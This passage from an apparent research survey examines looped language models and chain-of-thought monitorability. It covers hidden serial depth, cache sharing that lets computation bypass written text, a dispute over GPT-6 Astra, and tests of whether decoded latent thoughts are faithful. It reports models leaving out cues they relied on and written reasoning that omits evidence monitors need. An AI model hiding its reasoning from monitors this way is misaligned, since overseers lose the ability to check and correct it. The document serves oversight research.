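where $N$ is the number of layer applications. The table applies this to Huginn, to Ouro and to Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter looped model that Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Loop the Loopies!*. The text length is 4,096 tokens throughout. The figures are rough, because Ouro and Huginn have more normalization steps than a standard transformer.

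| Model | Stored layers | Iterations | Layer applications | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopie-20B | 27 | 2 | 54 | 4,200 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 4 | 96 | 7,000 |
| Huginn | 8, of which 4 repeat | 32 | 132 | 10,700 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 | 14,000 |
| Ouro-2.6B, at twice its trained depth | 48 | 8 | 384 | 28,000 |

Redwood found no open model with written reasoning whose depth exceeds 17,000. Ouro-2.6B is tiny by current standards and already comes close to that, and at eight iterations it goes well past it. (Redwood's gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so its figures aren't comparable with the 11,662 for Gemma.)

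Depth measures only how much hidden reasoning a model could do, and a model may do much less. This seems to be true of Ouro, since most of its tokens settle in the first iteration. The measure can also be misleading in some cases. Redwood considers the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro a flaw in its own definition of depth, because the extra depth comes from long chains of operations that do very little computing.

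### When iterations share an attention cache

These counts assume that every iteration keeps its own attention cache. For example, the third iteration at one position reads only what the third iteration cached at earlier positions. Information that doesn't appear in the text can still reach later positions, but it cannot return to an earlier iteration. The longest chain of hidden iterations that ends at any token is therefore $T$, however long the text becomes.

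Separate caches take a lot of memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that the cache grows in proportion to the number of iterations, which can make looped models impractical on small devices. Ouro-2.6B stores 2,048 numbers for keys and 2,048 for values for each token each time it applies a layer. At 16 bits per number, a text of 10,000 tokens takes 15.7 GB with four separate caches and 3.9 GB with one shared cache. The model's weights take about 5.2 GB, so developers have a strong reason to share one cache across iterations.

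Suppose that every iteration reads the cache left by the last iteration at earlier positions. The first iteration at a new token can then use what the fourth iteration worked out at the token before, and its own results feed the next three. Each additional token lengthens the chain by $T - 1$ iterations, so after $n$ tokens it can reach

$$T + (n-1)(T-1) \text{ iterations}.$$

With four iterations and 1,000 tokens, this comes to 3,001 iterations. In Ouro-2.6B that would be about 144,000 layer applications instead of 192. The model still runs only four iterations per token, but this no longer limits the hidden computation, which can bypass the written tokens.

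Geiping and colleagues tried several kinds of cache sharing on Huginn without retraining it. In one, each token gets a fixed number of cache slots, $k$, and iteration $i$ uses slot $i \bmod k$. With 16 slots and 32 iterations, the 17th iteration overwrites the first one's entry, so the next token's first iteration reads a result from the 17th. Each token can then add 16 iterations to the chain. With only four slots, Huginn scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 5.63 with the ordinary cache. It scored 5.56 in another version, where tokens stop looping when their predictions settle and later tokens read the deepest entry available.

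They also started each token's loop from the previous token's final state instead of random noise, which saved one or two iterations per token. This builds the same long chain without involving the cache.

Ouro also tolerates at least some forms of sharing. Kirin cites results from Ouro's developers in which the 1.4-billion-parameter model generated text with a single cache. Keeping only the last iteration's entries, or an average over all four, barely reduced performance. Keeping only the first iteration's entries cut accuracy on GSM8K from 78.9% to 18.7%. This is unfortunate for oversight, because the first iteration's cache is the only one of the three that can't lengthen the chain, since it contains no results from later iterations to pass back.

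The chain grows only while the model generates tokens one at a time. When the model processes a prompt in parallel, no token has finished a later iteration, so there is nothing to send back to an earlier one. Nothing in the training of Huginn or Ouro would teach them to reason along such a path, though a model trained with a shared cache might learn to.

The length of the chain also depends on the order of the loop. Loopie applies each layer twice before moving on to the next, while Ouro runs the whole stack and then starts again. If Loopie shared its cache, each new token would add one layer application to the chain, compared with 27 for a 27-layer model that looped the whole stack twice. A limit that holds for a whole answer therefore has to specify how the caches work as well as the number of iterations per token.

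### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used a looped design in GPT-6 Astra, which was about to be released. Kahn (2026) collected the reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the few red lines in the industry. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, asked the company to lead work on an industry standard.

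OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph in its frontier models, Astra included, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, so this gives only a relative figure. He also did not say whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer, which would matter a great deal if Astra's iterations shared a cache.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from the same week, finds the statement mostly reassuring. It argues that the difficulty of monitoring a model depends on its total depth, whether or not layers are repeated, so 32 layers looped twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. The post also quotes two researchers who were less satisfied.

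Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's depth measure, wrote that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for the number of iterations that OpenAI had set low for now. An ordinary model has no such dial, because making it deeper requires adding and training new layers. Whether a looped model has one depends on its training. Huginn, trained at random depths averaging about 32 iterations, can run 64. The base Ouro models, trained mostly at four, get slightly worse at five and six. So Greenblatt's concern applies mainly if Astra was trained with more iterations than it now uses, or if a little fine-tuning would make more iterations useful. Greenblatt asked OpenAI about both.

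Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, objected that the limit was too high and called a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". The circuit complexity experts he had consulted agreed that a depth limit gives real assurance only if it is very low. The post cites a much looser criterion from the researcher Fabien Roger, under which a model still relies mainly on text as long as no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. Roger estimates that one pass through GPT-3 takes 400 operations, so his criterion would allow 250 iterations.

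The theory supports Irving here. The results that Brown-Cohen and colleagues build on describe how the required depth grows with problem size, but they don't identify any task that needs more than 192 layers. The post also includes an estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete without written reasoning. If so, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long, so a factor of two would be a large allowance. The estimate is shaky by the post's own account, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones.

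OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought monitorability fell substantially compared with earlier models. Most of the gap with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from shorter written reasoning that often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests. It remained on two because Astra's answer had been influenced by something in the prompt, but the reasons it gave looked independent of that influence. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse. Astra could also do far more without written reasoning. OpenAI cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of tasks it can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

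OpenAI's Pachocki said that monitorability was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI alignment researcher Tomek Korbak called the decline a byproduct of models becoming more intelligent. OpenAI makes a narrower claim in the system card, where it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater ability to control what its written reasoning looks like. It found that this ability increased along with what Astra can do without written reasoning.

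That correlation doesn't settle the question, because extra depth could increase what a model can do without writing. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. OpenAI has seen the architecture and Redwood hasn't, so OpenAI's view deserves some weight. But OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of Astra with an otherwise identical model of lower depth, and outsiders can't check its explanation without one.

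### Redwood's disclosure proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, is meant to make such claims checkable. It asks AI companies to regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification. It also asks them to share their evidence on monitorability and let third-party experts review it and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. Finally, it asks them to publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning, including how they intend to trade off performance against monitorability.

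The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier. A company wouldn't have to reveal its designs. Redwood suggests an outside evaluator could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false claims. The company could give each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by a published method. This would turn "within a factor of two of GPT-4" into a figure that outsiders could interpret.

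The proposal partly addresses Greenblatt's dial. Redwood considers the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure, but it also thinks it would be useful to know the greatest depth at which a model could easily run and still perform well. Instead of depth, companies could report how much a new design improves a model's performance without written reasoning, compared with how much it improves performance overall. That would help with Irving's objection, because it measures what the model can do with its hidden steps instead of counting them.

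### The same model with more iterations

The open Ouro models allow the comparison missing for Astra. Wang and colleagues at the University of Illinois ran the two reasoning-tuned versions with four, six and eight iterations and measured how often their written reasoning revealed what influenced the answer.

They used eight tasks. In five of them, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition that the model was supposed to take into account. Another language model read Ouro's reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged this cue and relied on it. A model may also answer correctly without needing the cue, so the score allows for that. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers with the cue, $b$ the share without it, and $m$ the share of correct answers with the cue that the monitor flags. Then

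$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{m}{(a-b)/a},\ 1\right).$$

Suppose Ouro gets a question right in all four attempts with the cue and in one of four without it. The cue then accounts for at least 75% of the correct answers. If the monitor flags half of those answers, the score is $0.5/0.75 \approx 0.67$. Wang and colleagues averaged this score over questions on which the cue helped at all three depths.

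The table gives the scores, in percent, when the prompt told the model not to mention the cue.

| Task | Ouro-1.4B, 4 iterations | Ouro-1.4B, 8 iterations | Ouro-2.6B, 4 iterations | Ouro-2.6B, 8 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 57.9 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| Health | 39.4 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 32.9 |
| Safety | 10.0 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
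| Law | 93.2 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 90.3 |
| Knowledge | 92.2 | 89.1 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| Preference | 99.1 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 97.2 |

Scores fell on logic, science and engineering in both models, with larger drops in the smaller one. Wang and colleagues describe the other five tasks as relatively stable, although the smaller model's score on health questions rose by 20 points. Without the instruction, the averages over all eight tasks barely changed, but science scores still fell by about 16 points in both models.

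Neither shorter reasoning nor lower accuracy explains the declines. The transcripts suggest that the models treat the guess differently with more iterations. They often work toward it openly at four iterations, but at eight they tend to present it as a check on their own reasoning or leave it out.

The accuracy figures don't support the explanation that the deeper models wrote less because they solved more in their hidden states. Without any cue, going from four to eight iterations raised average accuracy by only one or two points. On the logic questions, the larger model's unaided accuracy fell from 22% to 14%, so it can't have stopped mentioning the guess because it had become better at answering without it.

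Another explanation is that eight iterations is twice Ouro's trained depth, where Blayney and colleagues found that its behavior drifts. On all three tasks where scores declined, the larger model's scores rose between four and six iterations, then fell at eight. This looks more like erratic behavior outside the trained range than a steady effect of depth. A model trained at eight iterations from the start might behave differently.

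Wang and colleagues also compared a looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Nanbeige runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications. When instructed not to mention the cue, it averaged 78.8%, while the ordinary models averaged between 66.2% and 79.3%. Without the instruction, it scored higher than all six. The comparison is loose because the models differ in their training data and much else, but it suggests that looping itself isn't the problem and that limiting total depth would be more useful than banning loops. However, Nanbeige is no deeper than many ordinary models, so the result can't show how monitorable a much deeper looped model would be.

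### What a limit costs

The first few iterations contribute most of a looped model's capability. The table shows how much each iteration adds. OlympiadBench consists of competition-level problems. Its scores come from Zhu and colleagues, and those for one and two iterations are as cited by Kirin. Geiping and colleagues tested Huginn on ARC-Easy and MMLU, which are multiple-choice tests.

| Model and test | Iterations | Accuracy | Points per added iteration |
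|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 1 to 2 | 19.0% to 68.6% | 49.6 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2 to 4 | 68.6% to 76.4% | 3.9 |
| Huginn, ARC-Easy | 4 to 8 | 57.2% to 66.1% | 2.2 |
| Huginn, ARC-Easy | 8 to 16 | 66.1% to 68.4% | 0.3 |
| Huginn, ARC-Easy | 16 to 32 | 68.4% to 69.9% | 0.1 |
| Huginn, MMLU | 4 to 8 | 23.3% to 24.9% | 0.4 |
| Huginn, MMLU | 8 to 16 | 24.9% to 29.2% | 0.5 |
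| Huginn, MMLU | 16 to 32 | 29.2% to 31.4% | 0.1 |

Halving Ouro's depth to two iterations would lower its OlympiadBench score by about eight points, and halving Huginn's to 16 would lower its scores on these tests by one or two. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so Huginn does no better than chance there at eight iterations or fewer. Limiting iterations reduces accuracy more when the prompt gives the model more information to use. On the harder version of ARC, Huginn's accuracy levels off after 8 to 12 iterations if the prompt contains no worked examples, but only after about 20 with one example and 32 with 25 or more. A limit chosen on short questions could therefore be too low for long documents.

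Extra iterations add little to Huginn's math accuracy unless it can write out its reasoning. With written reasoning and worked examples, it solves none of the GSM8K problems at one iteration and 35–42% at 32, depending on how strict the scoring is. A severe limit on iterations would therefore also damage the readable reasoning it is meant to encourage.

Cutting iterations from a finished model exaggerates how much the limit lowers accuracy, though, because the model never learned to work within it. Geiping and colleagues trained a second model with Huginn's design that always ran the core once. After 180 billion tokens of training, it scored 46.4% on ARC-Easy, while Huginn at the same stage scored 53.6% with 32 iterations and 34.0% with one. The limit lowered the score by about 20 points when imposed after training and by about seven when the model trained under it. On GSM8K with written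 reasoning, the single-pass model did much worse, scoring about 2% compared with Huginn's 9–10%.

A developer who gives up iterations can also use the saved computation for something else, such as more parameters. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro-1.4B, with four iterations, performs about as well as the ordinary Qwen3-4B, scoring higher on GSM8K (78.9% to 72.9%) and lower on MMLU (67.4% to 73.2%). Looping therefore saves roughly two thirds of the parameters here, but it doesn't save computation, since running a model four times takes about four times as much. Gao and colleagues argue that Ouro-2.6B should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of 112 billion. They write that in such comparisons, extra parameters have usually improved performance more than extra iterations.

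Gao and colleagues intend their own model, Loopie-20B, to be the exception. They started from an ordinary design with 48 layers and 30 billion parameters, halved the number of layers and ran each one twice. This left the nominal amount of computation unchanged but halved the memory needed for intermediate results in training, which made the hardware more efficient. They used the gain to make the model wider and slightly deeper. Loopie-20B does about 42% more computation per token than the original design in the same training time, and they report that it performs substantially better.

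Loopie applies only 54 layers, compared with 48 in the ordinary model it started from. The number of iterations has also fallen over time, from 32 in Huginn (February 2025) to four in Ouro (October 2025) and two in Loopie (July 2026). A limit close to the depth of ordinary models would rule out Huginn and Ouro-2.6B but would hardly affect Loopie, which makes the best case for looping at scale, so at present such a limit seems to sacrifice little performance.

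Limiting models to two iterations may come to reduce performance more than it does now. *Looping Beyond Twice* (October 2026) presents a recipe for using more than two iterations in models like Loopie, where each token uses only part of the network. The largest model it tests has about 1.7 billion parameters. If the recipe also works at the scale of frontier models, developers who keep to two iterations will give up performance that their competitors can have.

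## Testing whether the decoded text describes the computation

Limiting a model's iterations restricts how much it can compute out of sight, but an overseer still has to determine whether the text decoded from the remaining iterations is accurate. Researchers have looked for three kinds of evidence that it is. The weakest is that a decoder recovers the steps people expect. Stronger evidence is that a control, such as a decoder that sees only the input, can't recover them. The strongest is that when researchers change the decoded content inside the model, the answer changes to match.

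The last kind matters most because only a narrow edit to the 17 distinguishes model A from model B in the bracket problem. Their decoded steps are identical, and model B would also pass many controls, since its state does contain 17.

### Recovering the expected steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a test of the first kind to find reference solutions in continuous thoughts. Their search accepted any of the top ten tokens, so it might have succeeded with almost any numbers. To check this, they also searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found the best of five such solutions only 2–8% of the time, which rules out chance matches as the explanation.

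Much of the success rate, though, depends on letting the search take a step's input numbers from the question instead of from the thoughts. Without this allowance, the rate for correct answers fell from 65–71% to 8–17% in three of the four models. Their thoughts usually show results such as 30 and 40, but not the numbers that produced them. The search also found a correct solution for 24–36% of wrong answers, although in those cases the thoughts encoded an incorrect solution more strongly.

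An overseer normally has no reference solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second method that proposes steps from the decoded numbers and checks each one by changing the prompt. Suppose a thought decodes to 17 and the proposed step is 9 + 8. The method changes the 8 in the prompt to a 5, runs the model again, and accepts the step if the thought now decodes to 14. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower, so a missing solution could warn an overseer that the answer may be wrong.

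These checks rule out a number that would have appeared regardless of the question. They can't distinguish model A from model B, because changing the prompt changes everything the model computes from it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational and add that their models may be unusually readable because they learned from written solutions.

### Controls for what a decoder could find anyway

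A decoder may find information in a late state that was already present in the input. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing* (2026), used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent-depth model with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input contained a leak that the model could exploit for reward. Linear probes at every iteration detected this perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

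Probes on the model from before reinforcement learning and probes on the input embeddings alone also scored 1.0. A single bit recording whether the input contained the leak scored 0.99. The perfect scores at every iteration were therefore not evidence of what the loop did. Fatima recommends an input baseline for every study that probes a recurrent model across its iterations. The result applies to exploits that are visible in the input, and Fatima expects probes inside the loop to be more useful for some other kinds of exploit.

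The same baseline would help check whether the decoder is doing the arithmetic itself. If the decoder writes an equally good solution from the states before the first iteration, its text is no evidence of what the later iterations computed.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) used a different control, which checks whether a probe is flexible enough to fit anything. They trained small looped models to follow a path around a ring of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the links in random order and gives a starting node, and the model must name the node a given number of steps ahead. From node 3, for example, four steps might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. The training loss applied only after the last iteration and did not reward the model for naming the nodes in between.

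They trained one probe to decode each intermediate node and a second on the same states with randomly shuffled labels. Their measure is the difference in accuracy on new prompts:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{true labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{shuffled labels}}.$$

The shuffled probes were never more than 19% accurate, and probes on an untrained model stayed at chance, about 6%. In a model that repeated four layers eight times, the correct nodes became decodable in order, at roughly one per iteration on eight-step questions. In a model that repeated eight layers four times, several nodes became decodable in each iteration. The probes read the position just before the answer, where the input token is always a space, so the node names couldn't have come from that token's embedding.

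Even a well-controlled probe can lead to the wrong explanation of where a result came from. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared Coconut and CODI with models that lacked the features supposed to explain why Coconut's and CODI's thoughts are readable. One of these, pause-as-thought, followed Coconut's training schedule but filled the thought positions with learned tokens, so no thought became the input to the next. On math problems, the language head decoded reference results more often from pause-as-thought than from CODI. A model fine-tuned on ordinary written reasoning showed similar patterns. On graph puzzles, pause-as-thought reproduced the pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as searching several paths at once.

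Finding a reference result in a continuous thought therefore isn't evidence that the chain of thoughts produced it. Pause-as-thought could still compute the result and use it within its ordinary layers. Aswal and colleagues next removed the thoughts at test time. The table gives accuracy for models based on GPT-2.

| Model | Math | Math, thoughts removed | Graph puzzles | Graph puzzles, thoughts removed |
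|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Pause-as-thought | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

On math, Pause-as-thought showed more reference results than CODI but lost only 5 points without its thoughts, while CODI lost 16. So how often the expected numbers appear is a poor guide to how much a model depends on them. On the graph puzzles, three of the four models didn't need their thoughts.

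Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results suggest that even on math, models' dependence on latent thoughts may come from training. They trained models that could answer directly, with written reasoning or with latent thoughts, using the same data for all three. On math, latent thoughts raised accuracy by at most 5.9 points over direct answers, and they slightly lowered it in two of the four models.

A model that can answer without a thought may still use that thought when it is present. On the graph puzzles, Aswal and colleagues amplified the directions in each thought that most affected the loss. In Coconut and pause-as-thought, this changed far more answers than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. However, they tested amplification up to 100 times and saw the effect only at high levels, which probably produce states the model would never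 reach on its own.

### Ouro's changing predictions

Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's successive predictions are evidence of faithful reasoning. Under their demanding standard, a thinking process is faithful if it follows a correct procedure and causes the answer, so altering an intermediate state should alter the final prediction. But they write that they cannot manipulate the latent process, and they use what they call an "observational proxy" instead.

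The proxy is whether Ouro's answer changes from one iteration to the next. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was asked whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora, many of them ambiguous, meant the same thing. Its answers after the second and third iterations agreed on 55.1% of the pairs, and those after the second and fourth agreed on 36.1%. Beyond the fourth iteration, the last one Ouro was trained to use, successive answers were almost always the same. A probe on the state at the end of one iteration also couldn't reliably predict the next iteration's answer.

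For comparison, Zhu and colleagues probed Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that writes out its reasoning. A linear probe predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUROC of 0.99, which they take to mean that the written reasoning hardly affected that answer. They argue that a faithful process should produce disagreements like Ouro's, because Ouro's early predictions aren't justifications for an answer that was already settled.

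This evidence does count against one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the model reaches its final answer by the second iteration and only repeats it afterward, and it shows that the third and fourth iterations affect the output. But two sets of random yes-or-no answers, each evenly split, would agree about half the time, so disagreement alone can't distinguish reasoning from noise. The 36.1% agreement is even lower, but a change in the model's default answer could produce agreement that low without any reconsideration of individual pairs. If the model answered yes to 90% of pairs after the second iteration and to 20% after the fourth, and the two sets of answers were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on only 26%.

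More importantly, a changing prediction doesn't show why it changed. The readings go from 17 to 34 to 30 in Model B too, and in the model that copied its answer from the user. The training loss on each state makes the head's prediction accurate, but later iterations can use parts of the state that barely affect the head. The decoded text can therefore omit information the model uses, although Zhu and colleagues argue that the loss makes the text a faithful snapshot of what the model represents.

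They also propose screening Ouro's early predictions for harmful content before the model finishes, because these are "strongly aligned" with the final ones. That may be true of most tokens, which are easy to predict. But on the ambiguous Quora pairs, the second iteration's predictions were a poor guide to the fourth's, and safety decisions can be ambiguous too.

### Swapping thoughts between paired problems

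Researchers can manipulate latent reasoning. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* describes FLaRe, a model that refines random noise over several passes into a thought made of eight vectors. The model answers from this thought, and a separate decoder can write the thought out as equations. The decoded thoughts contained all the reference results in order on 46–49% of questions. Random numbers met this criterion at most 0.3% of the time.

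The paper then tests whether the answer depends on the thought, using pairs of problems that differ in one number. For example, Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in three years. The intermediate value is 18 and the answer is 21. In the twin problem Ann is 8, so the intermediate value is 16 and the answer is 19. The researchers insert the model's thought from the twin problem while the model answers the original question. An answer of 19 means the model used the inserted thought, while 21 means it used the original question.

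Over 824 pairs, a model given the twin's written steps followed them 97% of the time. FLaRe followed the inserted thought on 37–40% of pairs, CODI on 32% and Coconut on 7%. Many failures occurred because the twin's thought was wrong. Among pairs where the model normally solved both problems, FLaRe followed the thought 91% of the time after its first training stage and 76% after its second, compared with 68% for CODI and 19% for Coconut.

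For pairs where an intermediate value changed, the researchers also checked whether the decoded text showed the twin's value. The table includes PCCoT, which refines all its continuous thoughts together over three passes.

| Model | Text shows the twin's value | Answer follows the twin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| PCCoT | 32.7% | 34.9% | 13.5% |
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
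| FLaRe, first stage | 81.0% | 44.1% | 40.5% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |

Coconut's text often shows the new value when its answer doesn't follow it. CODI's answer more often follows the new thought without the text showing it. FLaRe does better on both counts, but these figures imply that when its text showed the twin's value, the answer followed only about half the time. When the text didn't show it, the answer followed 12–19% of the time. So the text is informative but far from a reliable account of how the model reached its answer. The paper attributes most of the mismatches to thoughts that went wrong after the decoded value.

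Even with a perfect score, the thought might store only Ann's new age. The decoder could then compute 16 and 19 from it, and the model could compute 19 separately when it answers. The text and the answer would change together even though the thought contained neither 16 nor 19. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the 16 without changing the 8. FLaRe has an encoder that turns written equations into thoughts, so one could encode a deliberate mistake such as 8 × 2 = 17 and see whether the model answers 20.

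### Swapping states inside a looped model

Sesodia and colleagues tried a similar swap between the iterations of their looped models. They used two prompts that described the same ring but gave different starting nodes. After a chosen iteration, they took the states at two positions, the one just before the answer and the one at the answer's first digit, and copied them from the run on the second prompt (the donor) into the run on the first. They then let the remaining iterations finish.

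The answer clearly depends on the copied states, at least in most training runs. In three of five runs of the model with four layers and eight iterations, a swap after the second iteration produced the donor's answer at least 97% of the time on six-step questions. A fourth run reliably produced the donor's answer only when the swap came after the sixth iteration. The fifth run, which was also less accurate without a swap, produced the donor's answer 46–70% of the time.

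But the swap replaces everything in those states, so it doesn't show that the model uses the node that a probe decodes. A swap between prompts with different rings is a better test. Suppose the donor has reached node 6 on its own ring. If the later iterations use the copied states only as a record that the current node is 6, the model should continue from 6 along the links in the receiving prompt. It mostly didn't, reaching the expected node at most 19% of the time in one run and at about chance or below in the other four.

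Sesodia and colleagues don't establish the cause, but one possibility is that the state encodes a position in the prompt's list of links, and later iterations use that position instead of the node's name. The same position in another prompt would hold a different link. If so, these models would resemble model B, in that a probe can decode the node's name but later iterations use a different representation.

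Some runs also succeeded without decodable intermediate steps. A model with two layers and 16 iterations answered 99% of eight-step questions correctly, but the probes couldn't decode the second to seventh nodes at any iteration. The model's own language head was less informative than the probes. Its output followed the path in only one run for each of the three model shapes tested, and in the other runs it showed only the final answer.

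### Editing one decoded entity

Massoli and colleagues came closer to editing the decoded content alone. They used a released looped model that had memorized 2,000 invented facts about 200 entities. The model runs a four-layer block six times. Each question gives a starting entity and ten relations to follow, like a longer version of "Alice's son's wife's employer". Training rewarded only the last entity in the chain.

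They trained probes to decode the intermediate entities at each iteration. Before an iteration began, they found the furthest entity in the chain up to which the probes had confidently decoded every link. They then took a donor question that had reached the same point from a different starting entity and had the same relations left to follow. Instead of copying its whole state, they changed only the part that the probe used to tell entities apart:

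$$h' = h + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h).$$

Here $h$ is the original state at one token position, which has 768 dimensions, and $P$ keeps only the difference along the probe's 199 directions. As a control, Massoli and colleagues made an edit of the same size along 199 random directions. The table shows how often the model gave the donor's final answer.

| Edit before iteration | Last decoded entity | Entity directions | Whole state | Random directions |
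|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1st | 97.2% | 98.4% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 3rd | 94.3% | 96.2% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 5th or 6th | 79.1% | 84.3% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 8th | 88.4% | 92.4% | 20.8% |

Changing about a quarter of the state's dimensions had nearly the same effect as replacing all of them, so most of what later iterations use from that position lies in the directions that identify the entity. This is how model A, not model B, behaves.

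After the edit, the model seems to have continued the chain from the new entity rather than copied an answer that the donor had already computed. One iteration after edits at iterations 2 to 4, probes correctly decoded the next two entities in the donor's chain in 81–98% of cases, but the donor's final answer almost never appeared before the fifth iteration.

In another control, Massoli and colleagues used donors that had reached the same entity by a different route. If later iterations also depended on the route, the edit should have disrupted those iterations. The model kept its original answer in 99.57–99.87% of cases when they changed the entity directions, and in 98.33–99.52% when they replaced the whole state. Someone who knows the current entity and the remaining relations therefore knows nearly everything about that position that matters for the answer.

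This is the best evidence so far that a decoded word in a looped model can name what the computation uses. But it comes from one trained model, and every donor relied on the same facts, because the model stores them in its weights. The experiment has no equivalent of the swap between different rings, the test that the permutation models failed.

The decoder in this experiment was also a set of specially trained probes. Massoli and colleagues also applied the model's own language head at the answer position. Excluding the next-to-last entity, the head ranked an earlier entity in the chain first for at most 6.7% of questions. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a model of the same kind, and its vocabulary readout didn't recover the intermediate entities at any iteration. Someone using only the language head would have seen almost nothing of a chain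 that had been shown to lead to the answer. Failing to decode the expected steps is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't perform them.

### From synthetic tasks to open-ended text

These experiments work because the tasks are restricted. The permutation models have a vocabulary of 18 tokens and at most about 26 million parameters, and each intermediate node has one correct value. Massoli and colleagues leave ordinary text for future work. Sesodia and colleagues don't claim that orderly steps form in models trained on general text, where a correct intermediate step is usually undefined. They suggest that Lu and colleagues found little sign of such steps in Huginn partly because Lu and colleagues used lenses and didn't train probes. Another reason may be that Huginn was trained with random numbers of iterations.

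The edit is still easy to define for some questions in ordinary language. For the question about the boot-shaped country, changing "Italy" to "Japan" in the intermediate state should change the answer from the euro to the yen. Predicting how a reply should change is much harder if an experimenter edits a state that decodes to "cautious" or "the user is upset". Several replies might be reasonable, and an unchanged reply wouldn't necessarily mean that the decoded text was wrong.

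Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, show how much the type of question can matter. They tested whether monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint. They ran each question with and without a sentence in which the user suggested the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if its answer matched the hint only when the hint was present. The monitor saw only the run with the hint, so it had to distinguish a copied answer from one the model would have given anyway.

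The models were CODI and a version of CODI with SIM-CoT's decoder, both based on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The original versions of both models did worse on math problems with a correct hint than without one. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all their models to use hints, so the test is about detecting a trained behavior.

A monitor trained on text decoded from the latent thoughts could do as well on math as one that read the model's internal states directly, but not on commonsense questions. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a correct math answer limits what the steps leading to it can be, so a copied answer may not fit the decoded calculation. Many lines of reasoning can support the same commonsense answer, so a copied one can look well supported. When they tested the monitors on a new set of questions, the monitors mostly kept their performance on math but did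 worse on commonsense reasoning. An overseer therefore can't assume that a decoder that exposes copied answers in arithmetic will also do so in ordinary conversation.

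## What further training does to a readable state

An intervention can show that a decoded word is faithful, but only for the weights the experimenter tested. Developers usually keep training a language model after it has learned to predict text, often with reinforcement learning. Every update changes the weights, so the decoded text can stop describing the computation even if nobody intends this.

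### How reward reaches the decoded text

A task reward depends only on the model's output, for example on whether the final answer is correct. In the common method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to each question and training scores each answer relative to the others. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage $A$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Leaving aside a division by the answer's length, the gradient is

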